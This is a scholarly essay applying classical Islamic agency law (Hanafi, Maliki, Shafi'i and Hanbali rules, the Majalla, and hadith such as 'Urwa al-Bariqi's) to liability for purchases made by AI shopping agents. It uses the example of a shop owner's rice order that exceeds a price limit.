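Al-Baqir's distinction between trading and borrowing would be easy to apply to AI agents. A user who gives an agent a prepaid card has let it spend, while a user who gives it an open line of credit has let it borrow. On this view, only the second user would be liable for the agent's debts.

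### The slave analogy for AI

Saparwadi and colleagues set out their comparison as a formal analogy:

1. The original case is the slave, who acts under his master's control.
2. The new case is the AI system, which acts through its programmed algorithms.
3. The common ground is dependence on somebody else's will and the lack of full legal capacity.
4. The ruling is that liability falls on the master, and therefore on the AI system's owner or creator.

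They class this as an inferior analogy (qiyas adna), in which the ground is weaker in the new case than in the original. Their example is extending the ban on wine to beer, which intoxicates less. Earlier in the article they call the slave comparison an analogy of equals, so they do not seem to have settled how strong it is.

Saparwadi and colleagues' account of the classical rule is also doubtful. They write that the slave had no dhimma and that his master was fully responsible for all his trading debts. Hanafi law contradicts both claims. The master could lose no more than the slave and his earnings, and any unpaid balance remained the slave's own debt, deferred until he became free, which would be impossible if he had no dhimma. They later mention this kind of deferred debt for a slave who exceeds his permission. The Shafi'i rule is closer to their claim if *Encyclopaedia Iranica* describes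 it correctly, but not if al-Nawawi does.

The Hanafi rule, applied faithfully, would favor the user. The seller could claim only the money in the AI agent's account and the AI agent itself, and one customer's access to a program would sell for little at auction. Slave law therefore does not support making the user liable for everything. Saparwadi and colleagues have a better argument for that in the maxim that whoever benefits from a thing must bear its risk, which applies without comparing the AI agent to a slave.

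It is also unclear who the master is. A slave's master usually owned him, gave him permission to trade and took the profit. With an AI agent, the provider owns the software, the shop owner gives the order, and both profit. Saparwadi and colleagues assign liability at different points to the owner, the user, the programmer and the creator. In classical law, the permission had to come from the owner because it put the owner's property at risk. A strict analogy might therefore make the provider the master and the shop owner someone who has hired the slave.

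They are also inconsistent about limits. They first argue that an AI system that exceeds its limits, because of a hacker or unforeseeable behavior, acts beyond its authority, so its principal is not automatically liable. Later they argue that the user bears every loss, including losses from bugs and mistaken predictions, and that no "AI error" can reduce human liability. If the AI agent paid 430 dinars, the shop owner could cite the first argument against the seller, and the seller could cite the second in response.

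One could perhaps reconcile the two by separating whether a contract binds the user from whether he must compensate somebody for damage, but Saparwadi and colleagues do not do so. The comparison with a slave does not help here. They hold that a slave who exceeded his permission could owe the debt himself once he was free, but software will never be able to pay.

They raise the most obvious objection themselves, that a slave has reason and an AI system does not. In their account, liability passed to the master because the slave lacked freedom, not reason. They reply that if the law transfers liability for a being with reason, it must do so all the more for a thing without it.

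That reply may work for liability, but it doesn't explain how a valid contract came about. The slave understood and agreed to the purchase for which his creditors wanted payment. Hanafi jurists let a guardian permit a child to trade on the same terms as a slave, but only if the child understood buying and selling. Lifting the bar on trading for somebody without that understanding would have achieved nothing. Saparwadi and colleagues try to fill this gap with functional discernment, but a jurist who accepts that software has discernment of any kind can compare it to the child instead of the slave.

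The AI system's restricted mandate fits the Shafi'i view, under which a slave acts on limited authority from his master, but not the Hanafi view, under which the master could not limit the slave's permission to one trade.

Seyyed Hoseini and Pooryoosofizade propose a "smart slave" theory, which compares AI systems that learn with the authorised slave. They hold that contracts made through such systems have the same legal nature as the slave's contracts, and that the capacity, intention and consent required for a valid contract are all present. They prefer this theory to the tool theory, which they think faces serious objections now that AI has advanced so much.

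Supporters of the slave theory are right that a learning system which picks its own supplier resembles a trader more than a pen. But the slave intended to buy what he bought, and it is disputed whether software intends anything by its offers. If the intention is the user's, the slave theory has the same problem as the tool theory. Twelver jurists also accept very little analogy, so supporters would have to show them that contracts made by software and by a slave are the same in nature, not just similar.

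### Moral objections to the slave model

The authorised slave was a human being, and the rule protected his creditors by having him sold. He could lose his home and companions because a shipment of cloth had failed. A model that presents this as a neat way to allocate commercial risk leaves out the slave, who bore most of that risk.

Other legal systems also recognised a slave's capacity for judgment when this was profitable. Tippett's *Enslaved Agents* examines business disputes from the American South between 1798 and 1863. The courts generally accepted that an enslaved worker could act as the slaveholder's agent and bind a third party to a bargain, which served slaveholders' economic interests. The Islamic rules differed in many ways, but they also let a master profit from the judgment of a slave he could sell.

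A related objection is that the model puts people and software on one scale. Saparwadi and colleagues partly answer it by classing slaves as human beings with diminished capacity and AI systems as objects. But they add that if AI proved to have a consciousness equal to human reason, the analogy could become one between equals. A conscious AI system would then be in the position of an actual slave, which a modern jurist is unlikely to want. A jurist could reply that he is borrowing a rule about debts without approving of slavery, but the rule's imperfect fit with software weakens that reply.

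### The animal

Saparwadi and colleagues also call the AI system a "digital animal" whose owner is responsible for it, much as a farmer is responsible for cattle he fails to supervise. The comparison is useful mainly for thinking about control. An animal moves by itself, cannot reason and sometimes surprises its owner, who controls it by training it and fencing it in.

The shop owner can also fence in an AI agent, for example by having his bank refuse any payment above 400 dinars. That limit holds even if the agent misreads its instructions or a dishonest seller tricks it. If he only types the limit into the order, he relies on the agent to follow it, as a rider relies on a trained horse to stop on command.

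People cannot instruct an animal to find the cheapest rice in the city, and sellers do not make contracts with animals, so the animal comparison cannot determine whether a shop owner has bought the rice his AI agent ordered. The comparison is more relevant when an AI agent damages a stranger's property, but even then it only fits if one keeper controls the agent. The shop owner can restrict the agent's access, but only the provider can retrain it, so each has part of the control that a farmer has over his cattle.

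## The mandate: what an agent is authorised to do

An agent's mandate is the set of acts his principal has authorised, including any limits on them. Even a jurist who regards an AI agent as a mere tool has to work out the mandate's extent, because he must decide whether the shop owner's own consent covered the purchase. Hanafi jurists developed the rules through cases about horses, cloth and grain, all involving human agents. The rules are easiest to follow with a human agent, so this section first supposes that the shop owner sends his nephew for the rice, and returns to the software later.

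### Types of mandate

Under Article 1456 of the Majalla, a mandate can be absolute, or it can be limited by a condition, a date or the terms of the deal. "Sell my watch" is an absolute mandate. Under a conditional mandate to sell a horse if a certain merchant comes to town, the agent cannot sell until the merchant arrives. An agent told to sell some animals in April may sell them in April or later, but not earlier. An agent told to sell a watch for 1,000 piastres may not take less.

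Under the rule about April, the month fixes when the authority starts but not when it ends. A user who tells an AI agent to buy rice in April probably expects the order to lapse on the 30th, and would do better to say so. AAOIFI's standard on agency, which appears in IslamicMarkets' *Agency and the Act of an Uncommissioned Agent (Fodooli)*, lets the parties agree on an end date. The agent may not start new business after that date, but a deal he made before it stands even if its effects continue later. AAOIFI also allows a mandate under which the agent must consult the principal before he disposes of anything. The agency starts at once, but the agent must wait for the principal's answer before each deal, much like an AI agent that searches freely but asks before it pays.

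Malaysia's central bank uses only two classes, unrestricted and restricted agency. It defines even the unrestricted agent as someone appointed for a particular task, according to IslamicMarkets' *Wakalah Shariah requirements and optional practices*. AAOIFI distinguishes more clearly between what the agent may deal with (specific or general) and how he may do it (absolute or limited). "Sell my watch" is specific and absolute, and "manage all my property, but never sell on credit" is general and limited. A general agent may not give the principal's property away unless the principal has authorised gifts. The manager in a mudaraba has wider powers by default, including travelling with the capital and appointing agents.

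The shop owner's order is specific and limited: rice, 100 kilograms, at most 400 dinars.

### How definite an order must be

Under articles 1459 and 1468, the agent must know enough about what he is to buy to carry out the order. "Buy me a horse" is definite enough, but "Buy me some cloth" is void because cloth comes in too many kinds. The principal has to name the kind, for example striped cloth, and either the sort, such as Damascus or Indian, or the price per roll.

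The detail a principal must give varies with the goods. For a house, he must give the district and the price, and for a pearl or a ruby, he must give the price. He never has to state the quality.

Under Article 1469, whether two things are of the same kind depends on their material, their use and how people make them. Cotton and linen differ in material. Wool and skin from the same sheep differ in use, because people weave carpets from the wool and make bags from the skin. Two wool felts can differ in kind because they are manufactured differently. Rice and rice flour are probably different kinds under this test, even though an online shop may list them on the same page.

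A principal can make a vague order valid by leaving the choice to the agent. "Buy me whatever cloth you think fit" is valid, although it is even less specific than "buy me some cloth", which is not. In the Hidaya, al-Marghinani explains that the principal has left the matter to the agent's judgement, so whatever cloth the agent buys complies with the order. Someone who just asks for cloth presumably has a particular cloth in mind, and the agent would have to guess which.

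For AI agents, this would oddly make "buy my wife a present" void and "buy whatever present you think she would like" valid, so a user who gives up more control would have a legally safer order. But al-Marghinani's explanation depends on the agent having an opinion. A jurist who denies that software has discernment could hardly defer to its judgment about presents. He might say instead that the user accepted in advance whatever the software would pick, but that reads much more into a few typed words.

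AAOIFI is more lenient about small gaps. It overlooks minor uncertainty that will not lead to a dispute. It also lets the principal authorise any form of investment under an absolute mandate to invest, although the agent must still respect custom and the principal's interest. This leniency seems sensible for everyday orders, since most people who ask for milk do not want to be questioned about the details.

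### Custom, season and circumstances

Under article 1473 of the Majalla, an agent told to buy milk must buy the kind that people in the district customarily use. As with the unspecified sort of rice, the local market supplies the missing detail, so an AI agent that assumes the most common meaning worldwide could buy the wrong milk.

General maxims in Hooper's translation reconcile this with reading an order closely. Words keep their literal meaning by default (article 12), but custom overrides it (article 40), and practices that merchants recognise count as terms of their contracts (article 44). The custom must be regular or universal. A habit shared only by the shop owner and his usual supplier might not qualify, even if the nephew knows about it.

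Custom also governs payment. An unqualified order to buy means to buy for money, so an agent who barters other property for the goods does not bind the principal (article 1483). An agent with an absolute power to sell may give credit, but only for as long as merchants usually do for such goods (article 1498). An instruction can also rule out credit by implication. Under the same article, an agent told to "sell this and pay my debt with the proceeds" may not sell on credit, because the principal evidently needs the money now.

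The principal's situation also limits what the agent may buy. Suppose a man who hires out horses asks an agent to buy him a horse, and the agent buys an Arab horse for 20,000 piastres. The order did not exclude Arab horses or set a price, but the purchase does not bind the principal because nobody in that business would want one (article 1478). By the same reasoning, an agent told to buy rice might be authorised to buy the cheapest broken rice for a maker of animal feed but not for a restaurant.

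An order for seasonal goods is for the coming season. Someone who orders a goat-hair cloak in spring wants it for that summer, and if the agent buys it after the season has ended, or in the following spring, it belongs to him (article 1484). An agent told to buy a piece of land may not buy it for his principal if somebody has built on it since the order, but an agent told to buy a house may still buy it if somebody has only plastered it (article 1472). These rulings would help a user whose AI agent completes an old order after the need has passed, or after the product on the seller's page has changed into something else.

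### Departures from the order

Under article 1479, an agent may not go against a limit in his mandate, but a departure that benefits the principal does not count as one. Article 1470 sets the boundary: goods of a different kind never bind the principal, however advantageous they are. Applied to the nephew's errand, the rules give these results:

| What the nephew does | Does it bind the shop owner? | Article |
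| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys 100 kilograms for 380 dinars | Yes | 1479 |
| Buys 100 kilograms for 420 dinars | No | 1479 |
| Buys only 50 kilograms, for 200 dinars | Yes | 1480 |
| Buys wheat at half the price | No | 1470 |
| Buys on credit for 400 dinars, with orders to pay cash | Yes | 1479 |
| Pays 400 dinars in cash, with orders to buy on credit | No | 1479 |

If the nephew buys the rice at 420 dinars, it belongs to him and not to his uncle. It doesn't matter that he thought the price reasonable, because his uncle had already decided what price was acceptable. Software that owns nothing can't become the owner of a purchase in this way.

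A purchase of half the rice binds the shop owner because dividing rice does no harm. The Majalla gives the example of an agent who buys three measures of corn when told to buy six. A purchase of half a roll of cloth would not bind the principal. If half of a thing is useless alone, Hanafi jurists treat the purchase as suspended until the agent buys the other half, and then it binds the principal.

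But article 1480 does not cover the price of the smaller quantity. Suppose the nephew pays 390 dinars for 50 kilograms, which is within the limit of 400 but nearly twice the rate his uncle had in mind. In the law of sale, under article 223, a buyer who contracts for 50 measures of corn at 500 piastres and receives 45 can cancel, or keep the 45 and pay 450. The price falls in proportion to the quantity, and the uncle's limit probably should too, so the nephew could pay no more than 200 dinars for half the rice.

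The results on credit follow from the buyer's interest. Credit lets him keep his money longer, and under article 1490 an agent who buys on credit must give his principal the same time to pay. A principal who wanted credit may not have the cash. An AI agent told to buy on thirty days' credit would therefore exceed its mandate if it charged the user's card immediately, even at the same price.

For a seller the interests are reversed. Sohail Zubairi, an Islamic finance adviser in Dubai, explains in *Defining the unrestricted agent* (Islamic Finance News) that an agent told to sell on credit may sell for cash at the same price. If an agent told to sell for cash gives credit instead, the agency "shall hang in the balance" until the buyer has paid in full or the principal ratifies the sale.

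A benefit to the principal does not excuse an unlawful deal. The Prophet's governor at Khaybar brought him excellent dates and said that people there exchanged two measures of poor dates for one of good. The Prophet told him to stop, because this was a kind of usury. So if the nephew gets six months to pay by agreeing to interest on the debt, he cannot defend the deal by saying he got better terms.

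### The hadith of 'Urwa al-Bariqi

'Urwa al-Bariqi, a companion of the Prophet, is the best-known example of an agent who did better than his instructions. According to *Mishkat al-Masabih 2932*, which cites al-Bukhari's collection, the Prophet gave him a dinar to buy a sheep. 'Urwa bought two, sold one for a dinar, and brought back the other sheep and the dinar. The Prophet prayed for a blessing on his business, and after that he would have made a profit even if he had bought dust.

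'Urwa went beyond his orders when he bought the extra sheep and again when he sold it, and jurists treat these as separate questions.

When an agent told to buy one sheep for a dinar buys two, the outcome in al-Nawawi's Shafi'i manual depends on what the sheep are worth. If both fit the description and each is worth a dinar, the better opinion is that both belong to the principal. If neither is worth a dinar, the purchase does not bind him. Maliki jurists generally let the principal choose whether to take the second sheep if the agent could have bought one alone.

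Hanafi jurists disagreed over a similar case about meat. A principal tells his agent to buy ten ritls, a measure of weight, for one dirham. The agent gets twenty ritls for the dirham, of meat that normally sells at ten ritls a dirham. Abu Hanifa said the principal had to accept only ten ritls, for half a dirham, because he had authorised the purchase of only ten. Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani said he had to accept all twenty. As al-Marghinani reports their argument, the principal had asked the agent to spend a dirham on meat, and merely supposed that it would buy ten ritls.

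The view of Abu Hanifa's pupils is attractive when more is clearly better, but a small shop may have nowhere to put 200 kilograms of rice. Abu Hanifa's own rule leaves the excess with the agent. A software agent cannot keep the excess, so a jurist would have to choose between making the user accept rice he did not order and making the seller take it back.

The sale is harder to explain because 'Urwa had no orders to sell anything. If both sheep belonged to the Prophet, 'Urwa sold the Prophet's property without permission. Hanafi and Maliki jurists treat this as the act of an unauthorised agent (fuduli), which the Prophet approved afterwards. In the dominant Shafi'i doctrine, a sale without authority is void and later approval cannot make it valid, so Shafi'i jurists suppose that 'Urwa already had a general mandate from the Prophet. Hanbali jurists are divided between the two views.

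The Hanafi reading fits the texts slightly better. In *Jami` at-Tirmidhi 1258*, 'Urwa himself says that he told the Prophet what had happened and then received the blessing, as one would expect if he was seeking approval. None of the versions mentions a general mandate, but they are so short that the omission proves little.

The hadith's transmission is also in some doubt. In *Sunan Abi Dawud 3384*, the narrator Shabib ibn Gharqada says he heard the report from "the tribe", without naming anyone. Al-Shafi'i reportedly made his opinion on unauthorised sales depend on whether the hadith was sound. Abu Dawud placed it in a chapter whose Arabic heading is about a mudaraba manager who departs from his instructions, so he evidently thought it relevant to partners as well as agents.

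A parallel report concerns another companion, Hakim ibn Hizam. He bought a sheep for one dinar, sold it for two, bought another for one, and returned with a sheep and a dinar, which the Prophet told him to give to charity. Ibn Abi Shaybah included it as *Hadith 39048* in a chapter refuting Abu Hanifa, who held that an agent who sells without orders is liable. The refutation is not strong, because an agent can be liable when his principal objects but not when the principal is pleased, and because this version has an unnamed man in its chain of narrators.

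According to IslamicMarkets' companion page of the same title, AAOIFI cites 'Urwa's report as evidence that agency is lawful and Hakim's for the rule that an unauthorised act waits for the owner's approval. The reports are weak support for letting an AI agent trade on its own initiative with the user's savings. Both companions had already made their profit when they reported to the Prophet, and neither report covers a loss, such as the second sheep dying before it could be sold.

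The reports about 'Urwa and Hakim do suggest that the profit belongs to the principal. 'Urwa handed over the dinar he had made, and the Prophet decided what Hakim should do with his. Zubairi writes that an agent who sells above the principal's minimum may keep the surplus, in addition to his fee, if their agreement does not mention it. That is hard to reconcile with what either companion did. If the shop owner's AI agent finds the rice for 380 dinars, its provider should not assume that it may keep the other 20 as a commission.

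### Limits on price

If the principal sets no price, an agent who buys may pay the market value or slightly more, but not a grossly excessive price (article 1482). The Arabic term, ghabn fahish, means a gross disparity between price and value. The English translation renders it as "flagrant misrepresentation", which is misleading because nobody has to have lied.

Article 165 defines it as a disparity of at least a twentieth for merchandise, a tenth for animals and a fifth for land and buildings. The thresholds rise as values become harder to judge. For rice worth 400 dinars, a twentieth is 20 dinars, so a shop owner who had set no price limit would be bound by a purchase at 415 but not at 420. Read strictly, though, the Majalla excludes goods sold by weight from merchandise (article 131), so a judge would have to apply the twentieth to rice by analogy. For goods with a fixed price, such as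 bread and meat, the agent may not overpay even slightly.

These limits protect only people who buy through somebody else. As *Laesio enormis in Muhammadan Law* (2009) explains, the parties to an Islamic contract can normally agree on any price, and a bad bargain alone gives neither party a remedy. Whether the law treats an AI agent as a tool or as an agent therefore affects the price its user must accept. If it is a tool, the shop owner has made his own bargain, and the high price alone does not release him. If the rules of agency apply, he can refuse rice at 420 dinars even though he forgot to set a limit.

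An agent who sells has much more freedom under the Majalla. With an absolute mandate, he may sell at any price, high or low (article 1494). This was Abu Hanifa's opinion, but his two pupils held the agent to a price that people in the market would accept.

In al-Marghinani's account, the pupils argue that custom limits an absolute order. Someone who orders coal, ice or an animal for sacrifice wants it when people need such things, although he does not say so. Likewise, someone who orders a sale wants an ordinary price. Selling far below value is partly making a gift, which the agent has no authority to do. Abu Hanifa answered that an absolute order should remain absolute, and that people do sometimes sell at a heavy loss when they badly need money or are tired of the thing.

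Al-Marghinani explains that Abu Hanifa did not let an agent buying goods pay any price because the agent might have bought them for himself, regretted it, and passed the bad bargain on to his principal. An agent selling his principal's watch cannot do quite the same thing. Abu Hanifa was equally suspicious of an agent who dealt with his own parents, children or wife, and did not permit it. His pupils allowed it at the market price, except with the agent's own slaves.

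A high purchase price can still be suspicious when the agent is an AI. The AI does not buy rice for itself and regret it, but its provider might own a shop or receive commissions from sellers. A low sale price could be suspicious too, for instance if the AI sells the user's goods to a company that the provider controls. The freedom Abu Hanifa gave selling agents is therefore less suitable for AI agents than it was for human agents in Kufa.

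AAOIFI's standard follows the pupils in restricting even an absolute agent, who may not sell below the market price, buy above it, barter or sell on credit without the principal's consent. Zubairi, by contrast, allows an unrestricted agent to sell for cash or on credit, and even below cost to cut the principal's losses, on the assumption that the agent knows the market. Zubairi therefore warns principals to appoint only people with the necessary expertise, and a principal who does not check bears the consequences.

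If an agent breaks a price limit, AAOIFI lets the principal keep or reject the contract, and measures compensation by the market price. Suppose the limit is 400 dinars, the market price is 410 and the agent pays 420. The agent owes the 10 dinars he paid above the market price, not the 20 he paid above the limit. AAOIFI reasons that requiring him to cover the full 20 would guarantee the principal a fixed result, which is too close to lending at interest. It takes the rule from the Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama, who also mentioned another view, that the deal is revoked.

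### An order that an AI agent follows too literally

AI agents are much better than earlier software at guessing what a user means, but they can still follow an order to the letter and miss its purpose. The classical cases are useful here because jurists often read the principal's order more narrowly than its wording to fit his purpose.

A principal who orders cloth to make a cloak, for example, need not accept a piece too small for a cloak, even if he never stated a length (article 1481). Al-Marghinani's case about meat is similar. If the twenty ritls are lean meat that normally sells at twenty for a dirham, Abu Hanifa and his pupils all agree that the agent must keep the whole purchase. The principal plainly wanted decent meat, so twenty ritls of lean meat at the normal price were not a bargain for him.

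Jurists were much less willing to widen an order on the basis of its purpose. The agent who brings wheat at half the price may be right that his principal only wanted something cheap to feed people, but the purchase still does not bind the principal. The departures that bind him involve a lower price or more time to pay, whose benefit hardly anybody could dispute. An AI agent that replaces an unavailable product with one it considers better has therefore probably exceeded its mandate under Islamic law, however well it reasons about the user's wishes.

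Delivery charges are a harder case. Suppose the AI agent buys the rice for 390 dinars plus 60 for delivery, when another seller wanted 410 including delivery. It has kept the price under 400, but the shop owner pays 40 dinars more in total. AAOIFI's standard gives some support to applying the limit to the price alone, because it lists transport among the expenses that a principal pays besides the price. The shop owner can reply that contracts follow intention and that merchants in his trade quote prices with delivery included. He should probably win if he can prove that custom. Otherwise, the limit applies only to the price of the rice, and the AI agent stayed within it.

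The rules do little to protect a user who doesn't state his purpose. If the shop owner needs the rice for a wedding on Friday but orders only "100 kilograms of rice", the agent can't infer the date from custom or from his trade, and rice that arrives on Monday still matches the order. He would have a much better case if he had typed "for a wedding on Friday", since article 1481 treats the cloak, also a stated purpose, as part of the order.

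An AI agent may also have access to the user's calendar, where the wedding is marked. Classical jurists expected an agent to know his principal's trade and the local season, but they did not expect him to search his principal's papers. Arguably, the shop owner connected his calendar so that the software would take such events into account. But most users connect a calendar once and forget about it, and it may also list three other weddings and a canceled one. Whether such information forms part of the order probably depends on why the user gave access to it, so a calendar he connected to plan deliveries should count for more than one he connected to schedule meetings.

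## Who is bound by the agent's contract, within and beyond the mandate

When an agent keeps to his mandate, the principal gets the goods. Hanafi jurists separated ownership of the goods from the rights of the contract (huquq al-'aqd), meaning the claims and duties of performance, such as paying, delivering and answering for defects. A shop owner could therefore own the rice his nephew bought for him while the nephew owed the seller the price.

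### Ownership and the rights of the contract

Under article 1461 of the Majalla, who is bound by the contract depends on whose name the agent uses. Suppose a nephew acting as his uncle's agent buys 100 kilograms of rice for 380 dinars and does not mention his uncle. The uncle owns the rice immediately, but the seller claims the price from the nephew, who has to pay even if his uncle has given him no money. The nephew can then recover the price from his uncle, and may keep the rice until his uncle pays (article 1491). If the rice is full of weevils, the nephew can return it on his own initiative, but once he has handed it to his uncle he needs his uncle's authority (article 1489).

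An agent who sells in his own name must deliver the goods and may collect the price. If a third person then proves that he owned the goods and takes them, the buyer claims his money back from the agent.

The nephew avoids all this by saying that he is buying for his uncle. The rights of the contract then belong to the uncle, and the nephew is like a messenger. Under article 1460, gifts, loans, pledges, deposits and partnerships are invalid unless the agent makes them in the principal's name, so an AI agent that pledged the shop owner's stock would have to identify the owner.

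Early Hanafi jurists disagreed about how ownership of the goods reaches the principal. Al-Karkhi thought that it passed through the agent for an instant. In the Hidaya, al-Marghinani preferred the view that it goes straight to the principal, just as firewood that a slave gathers belongs at once to his master. Because software cannot own anything, even for an instant, ownership could not pass through it as al-Karkhi described. This problem does not arise under al-Marghinani's view, which the Majalla follows.

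The other schools also give sellers a claim against the agent in many cases. Hanbali jurists attach the rights of the contract to the principal, but Ibn Qudama let a seller on credit claim the price from either man, treating the agent as a kind of guarantor. Al-Nawawi's Shafi'i manual has much the same rule if the seller knows about the agency. If the seller does not know, he can pursue the agent. In Maliki law, the agent owes the price unless he makes clear that he will not be responsible for it. According to Khalil ibn Ishaq, an agent does this by saying "So-and-so sent me for you to sell to him", but not by saying "so-and-so sent me to buy from you".

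Under any of these schools, a seller could thus often rely on the person in front of him and did not have to investigate a stranger's finances, but he cannot rely on an AI agent in this way.

### The child agent

Hanafi jurists had already dealt with an agent who could make a contract but not take on its duties, the discerning child of article 1458. If the shop owner sends a ten-year-old neighbor for the rice, the seller claims the 380 dinars from the shop owner, even if the child never mentioned him.

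Al-Marghinani explained that the child's words can make a contract, but his capacity is too limited for the law to make him perform it. He applied the same rule to a slave without permission to trade, because the slave's debts would have harmed his master. Hanafi commentators added that such a slave took on the contract's duties once he was free, but the child did not, even as an adult.

The child is therefore the closest classical case to an AI agent. The authorised slave is a weaker match on this point because he still owed his unpaid debts once he was free. The child has no such deferred debts, so the comparison doesn't require assuming that software will one day have money. An AI agent that buys within its mandate would bind the shop owner to pay and entitle him to complain about defects such as weevils, which fits what users and sellers already expect.

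But the comparison applies only if the AI agent has discernment. In Hanafi law, a contract made by a child who does not understand sales is void, so it does not bind his principal. A jurist who denies that software has discernment could hold the shop owner to the purchase only by treating it as the owner's own act.

Abu Yusuf also held that someone who deals with an agent and later discovers that the agent is a child may cancel, because he expected the person he bargained with to be answerable for the contract. Al-Marghinani compares this to finding a defect in the goods. By analogy, a wholesaler who thought he was corresponding with a human buyer might be entitled to cancel on learning that the buyer was software. The analogy is weaker if the shop owner has already paid, since the wholesaler then has little left to claim from anyone. The risk of cancellation still gives users a reason to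 let their AI agents identify themselves.

### One agent with several principals

An AI agent often works for many users, so a court may have to decide which of them a particular purchase belongs to. Under Article 1487, if two people separately ask an agent to buy the same thing, it belongs to the one he intended to buy it for. Because a court could hardly question software about its intent, it could look instead at whose order the software was processing and whose account it charged.

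Article 1486 is stricter about later explanations. If an agent told to buy a horse buys one without saying for whom, he cannot declare it his principal's after it has died or become lame. Otherwise he could keep the healthy horses and pass on the bad ones. A provider whose AI agents buy for thousands of customers could similarly assign each purchase after seeing how it turned out. The rule suggests that the record should name the customer before the goods arrive, and that the provider should not be able to edit it later.

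### Purchases and sales outside the mandate

The Majalla treats buying and selling differently when the agent exceeds his mandate. If he buys something the principal did not authorise, such as a sheep instead of a ram, the purchase is his own (article 1471). If he sells below the price the principal fixed, the sale takes effect only if the principal later approves it, which is called ratification (ijaza) (article 1495).

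The difference comes from what the agent can do for himself. The nephew can become the owner of the overpriced rice because he can pay for it. He cannot sell his uncle's freezer as his own, so a sale at 150 dinars when his uncle wanted 200 needs his uncle's approval. If he has already delivered the freezer, his uncle may make him pay for the loss.

Hanafi jurists regard an agent who exceeds his mandate in this way as an unauthorised agent (fuduli), like a stranger who sells someone else's property. Under article 1453, later ratification has the same effect as earlier authority. But article 378 requires the seller, the buyer, the owner and the goods to still exist at the time of ratification, so the uncle cannot ratify the sale once the freezer has burned.

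Hanafi jurists required that the unauthorised seller still exist when the owner ratifies the sale, because ratification turns the seller into an agent, who must then perform the contract. An AI agent never had to perform anything, so it should probably not matter if the provider has replaced the model by the time the user reads his messages.

A principal can ratify by conduct, but silence alone is not normally enough. The shop owner accepts the purchase if he opens the sacks and sells the rice to his customers, but not if he merely ignores an automatic message about it.

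### The schools on unauthorised acts

The schools' disagreement over 'Urwa's sale of the sheep extends to unauthorised sales in general, and they also differ over purchases:

| School | Sale of another's goods without authority | Purchase above the principal's limit, on credit and in the agent's own name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanafi | Awaits the owner's ratification | Belongs to the agent |
| Maliki | Awaits the owner's ratification | Belongs to the agent unless the principal accepts it |
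| Shafi'i | Void | Belongs to the agent |
| Hanbali | Void in the main view, suspended in another | In one view, belongs to the principal, and the agent pays the excess |

Shafi'i jurists rely on a hadith in which the Prophet tells Hakim ibn Hizam, "Do not sell what you do not have." They take it to forbid selling anything the seller neither owns nor has authority to sell. Hanafi jurists reply that Hakim had asked about selling goods to a customer and then going to the market to buy them. They read the hadith as forbidding people to sell as their own goods they have not yet acquired, and hold that it does not concern a sale for an absent owner. Hakim's question favors the Hanafi reading, although the Prophet's answer is general enough for either.

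Al-Marghinani adds the practical argument that a suspended sale cannot hurt the owner, who is free to refuse it, and may save him the trouble of finding a buyer and agreeing on a price. This is persuasive as long as refusing is no burden, but reviewing the sales might be a burden for a user whose AI agent leaves forty of them every morning.

His argument also assumes that the seller was competent to make a contract. If an AI agent has no discernment, its sale is void even in Hanafi law, and the user has nothing to ratify. The user could still accept the deal if the buyer is willing, but this would be a new contract, and the buyer could withdraw before it was concluded.

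Maliki law is more tolerant of small excesses. Khalil lets an agent exceed his purchase limit by a small amount, such as two dinars in forty, and the principal cannot refuse the purchase. The same proportion of a 400-dinar limit is 20 dinars, so a Maliki judge might make the shop owner accept rice at 420 dinars that a Hanafi judge would let him reject.

### Rice at 420 dinars

If the nephew buys the rice in his own name for 420 dinars, under Hanafi law he owns the rice and owes the price. If the market price is 410, he can resell the rice at a loss of 10 dinars, while the seller gets paid and the uncle keeps his money. If the nephew used his uncle's cash, he must return it.

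An AI agent can neither own property nor owe a debt, so applying article 1479 literally would mean that no one owned the rice or owed the seller for it.

The rule about children offers a better solution. The seventeenth-century Hanafi jurist al-Haskafi explained that an unauthorized purchase normally binds the buyer, but if the buyer is a child or under interdiction, the purchase awaits ratification by the person it was meant for. It also awaits ratification if the buyer names somebody else and the seller agrees to sell to that person. An AI agent owns nothing and usually enters the user's name and address on the order, so under both exceptions the 420-dinar purchase is probably a suspended contract, which the shop owner may accept or refuse.

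If he refuses, the seller has to take back the rice and refund the money. This leaves part of the cost with the seller, who has lost a sale and perhaps paid for two deliveries. The hardest question that the old rules leave open is whether the seller, the user or the provider should bear that cost.

The advantage of making the user pay is certainty. The shop owner chose the software, connected his card, and hoped to gain from its bargains. The seller saw an order for 420 dinars in the shop owner's name and could not have discovered the limit. However, classical law did not bind a principal just because the limit was secret. Article 1479 protects the uncle even though the seller at the market cannot see his limit either. That seller did not need the uncle's money because he could collect from the nephew. Supporters of user liability can therefore argue that the protection for principals depended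 on having a solvent agent, and should end when there isn't one. This argument is quite strong, but accepting it would mean changing the rule rather than applying it.

The provider looks more like the missing agent. It has assets, it can correct the fault that led the software to ignore the limit, and it can spread the loss over all its customers. If the law put the provider in the nephew's place, the provider would receive the rice, owe 420 dinars, and lose only 10 on resale. But an agent must accept his appointment, and most providers have agreed to supply software, not to buy rice. The shop owner may also have caused the mistake himself, for example by typing the limit in one message and apparently withdrawing it in another. So unless the provider's terms say otherwise, the user has a better case for claiming against the provider than the seller has for demanding the price from it.

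The case for leaving the loss with the seller depends largely on timing. If he has not yet shipped the rice, he loses little from a cancellation, and he could have asked for confirmation before accepting a large order. Cancellation would be much harder on him if he had already delivered the rice to a distant town. If the shop owner has sold the rice to customers, he has accepted the purchase by his conduct, and once they have eaten it, it cannot be returned. If sellers always had to wait for a human to ratify, they might refuse orders from AI agents or charge more for them.

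A workable compromise would let the user refuse an order that exceeds the agent's mandate if he does so promptly and before the seller has spent anything on it. After that he would be bound, but he could claim against the provider if its software was at fault. This stays close to the suspended contract, except that the user loses the freedom to wait, a freedom al-Marghinani thought harmless. Common-law courts reach some of the same results through apparent authority, which protects outsiders who rely on how a principal has presented his agent.

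### What current law says about automated contracts

Muslim jurists have not yet ruled collectively on this problem. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Conclusion of Contracts by Modern Means of Communication* (1990) accepted contracts that parties in different places make in writing, by messenger or through machines such as telex and computers. The resolution treats these machines only as carriers of words the parties have chosen.

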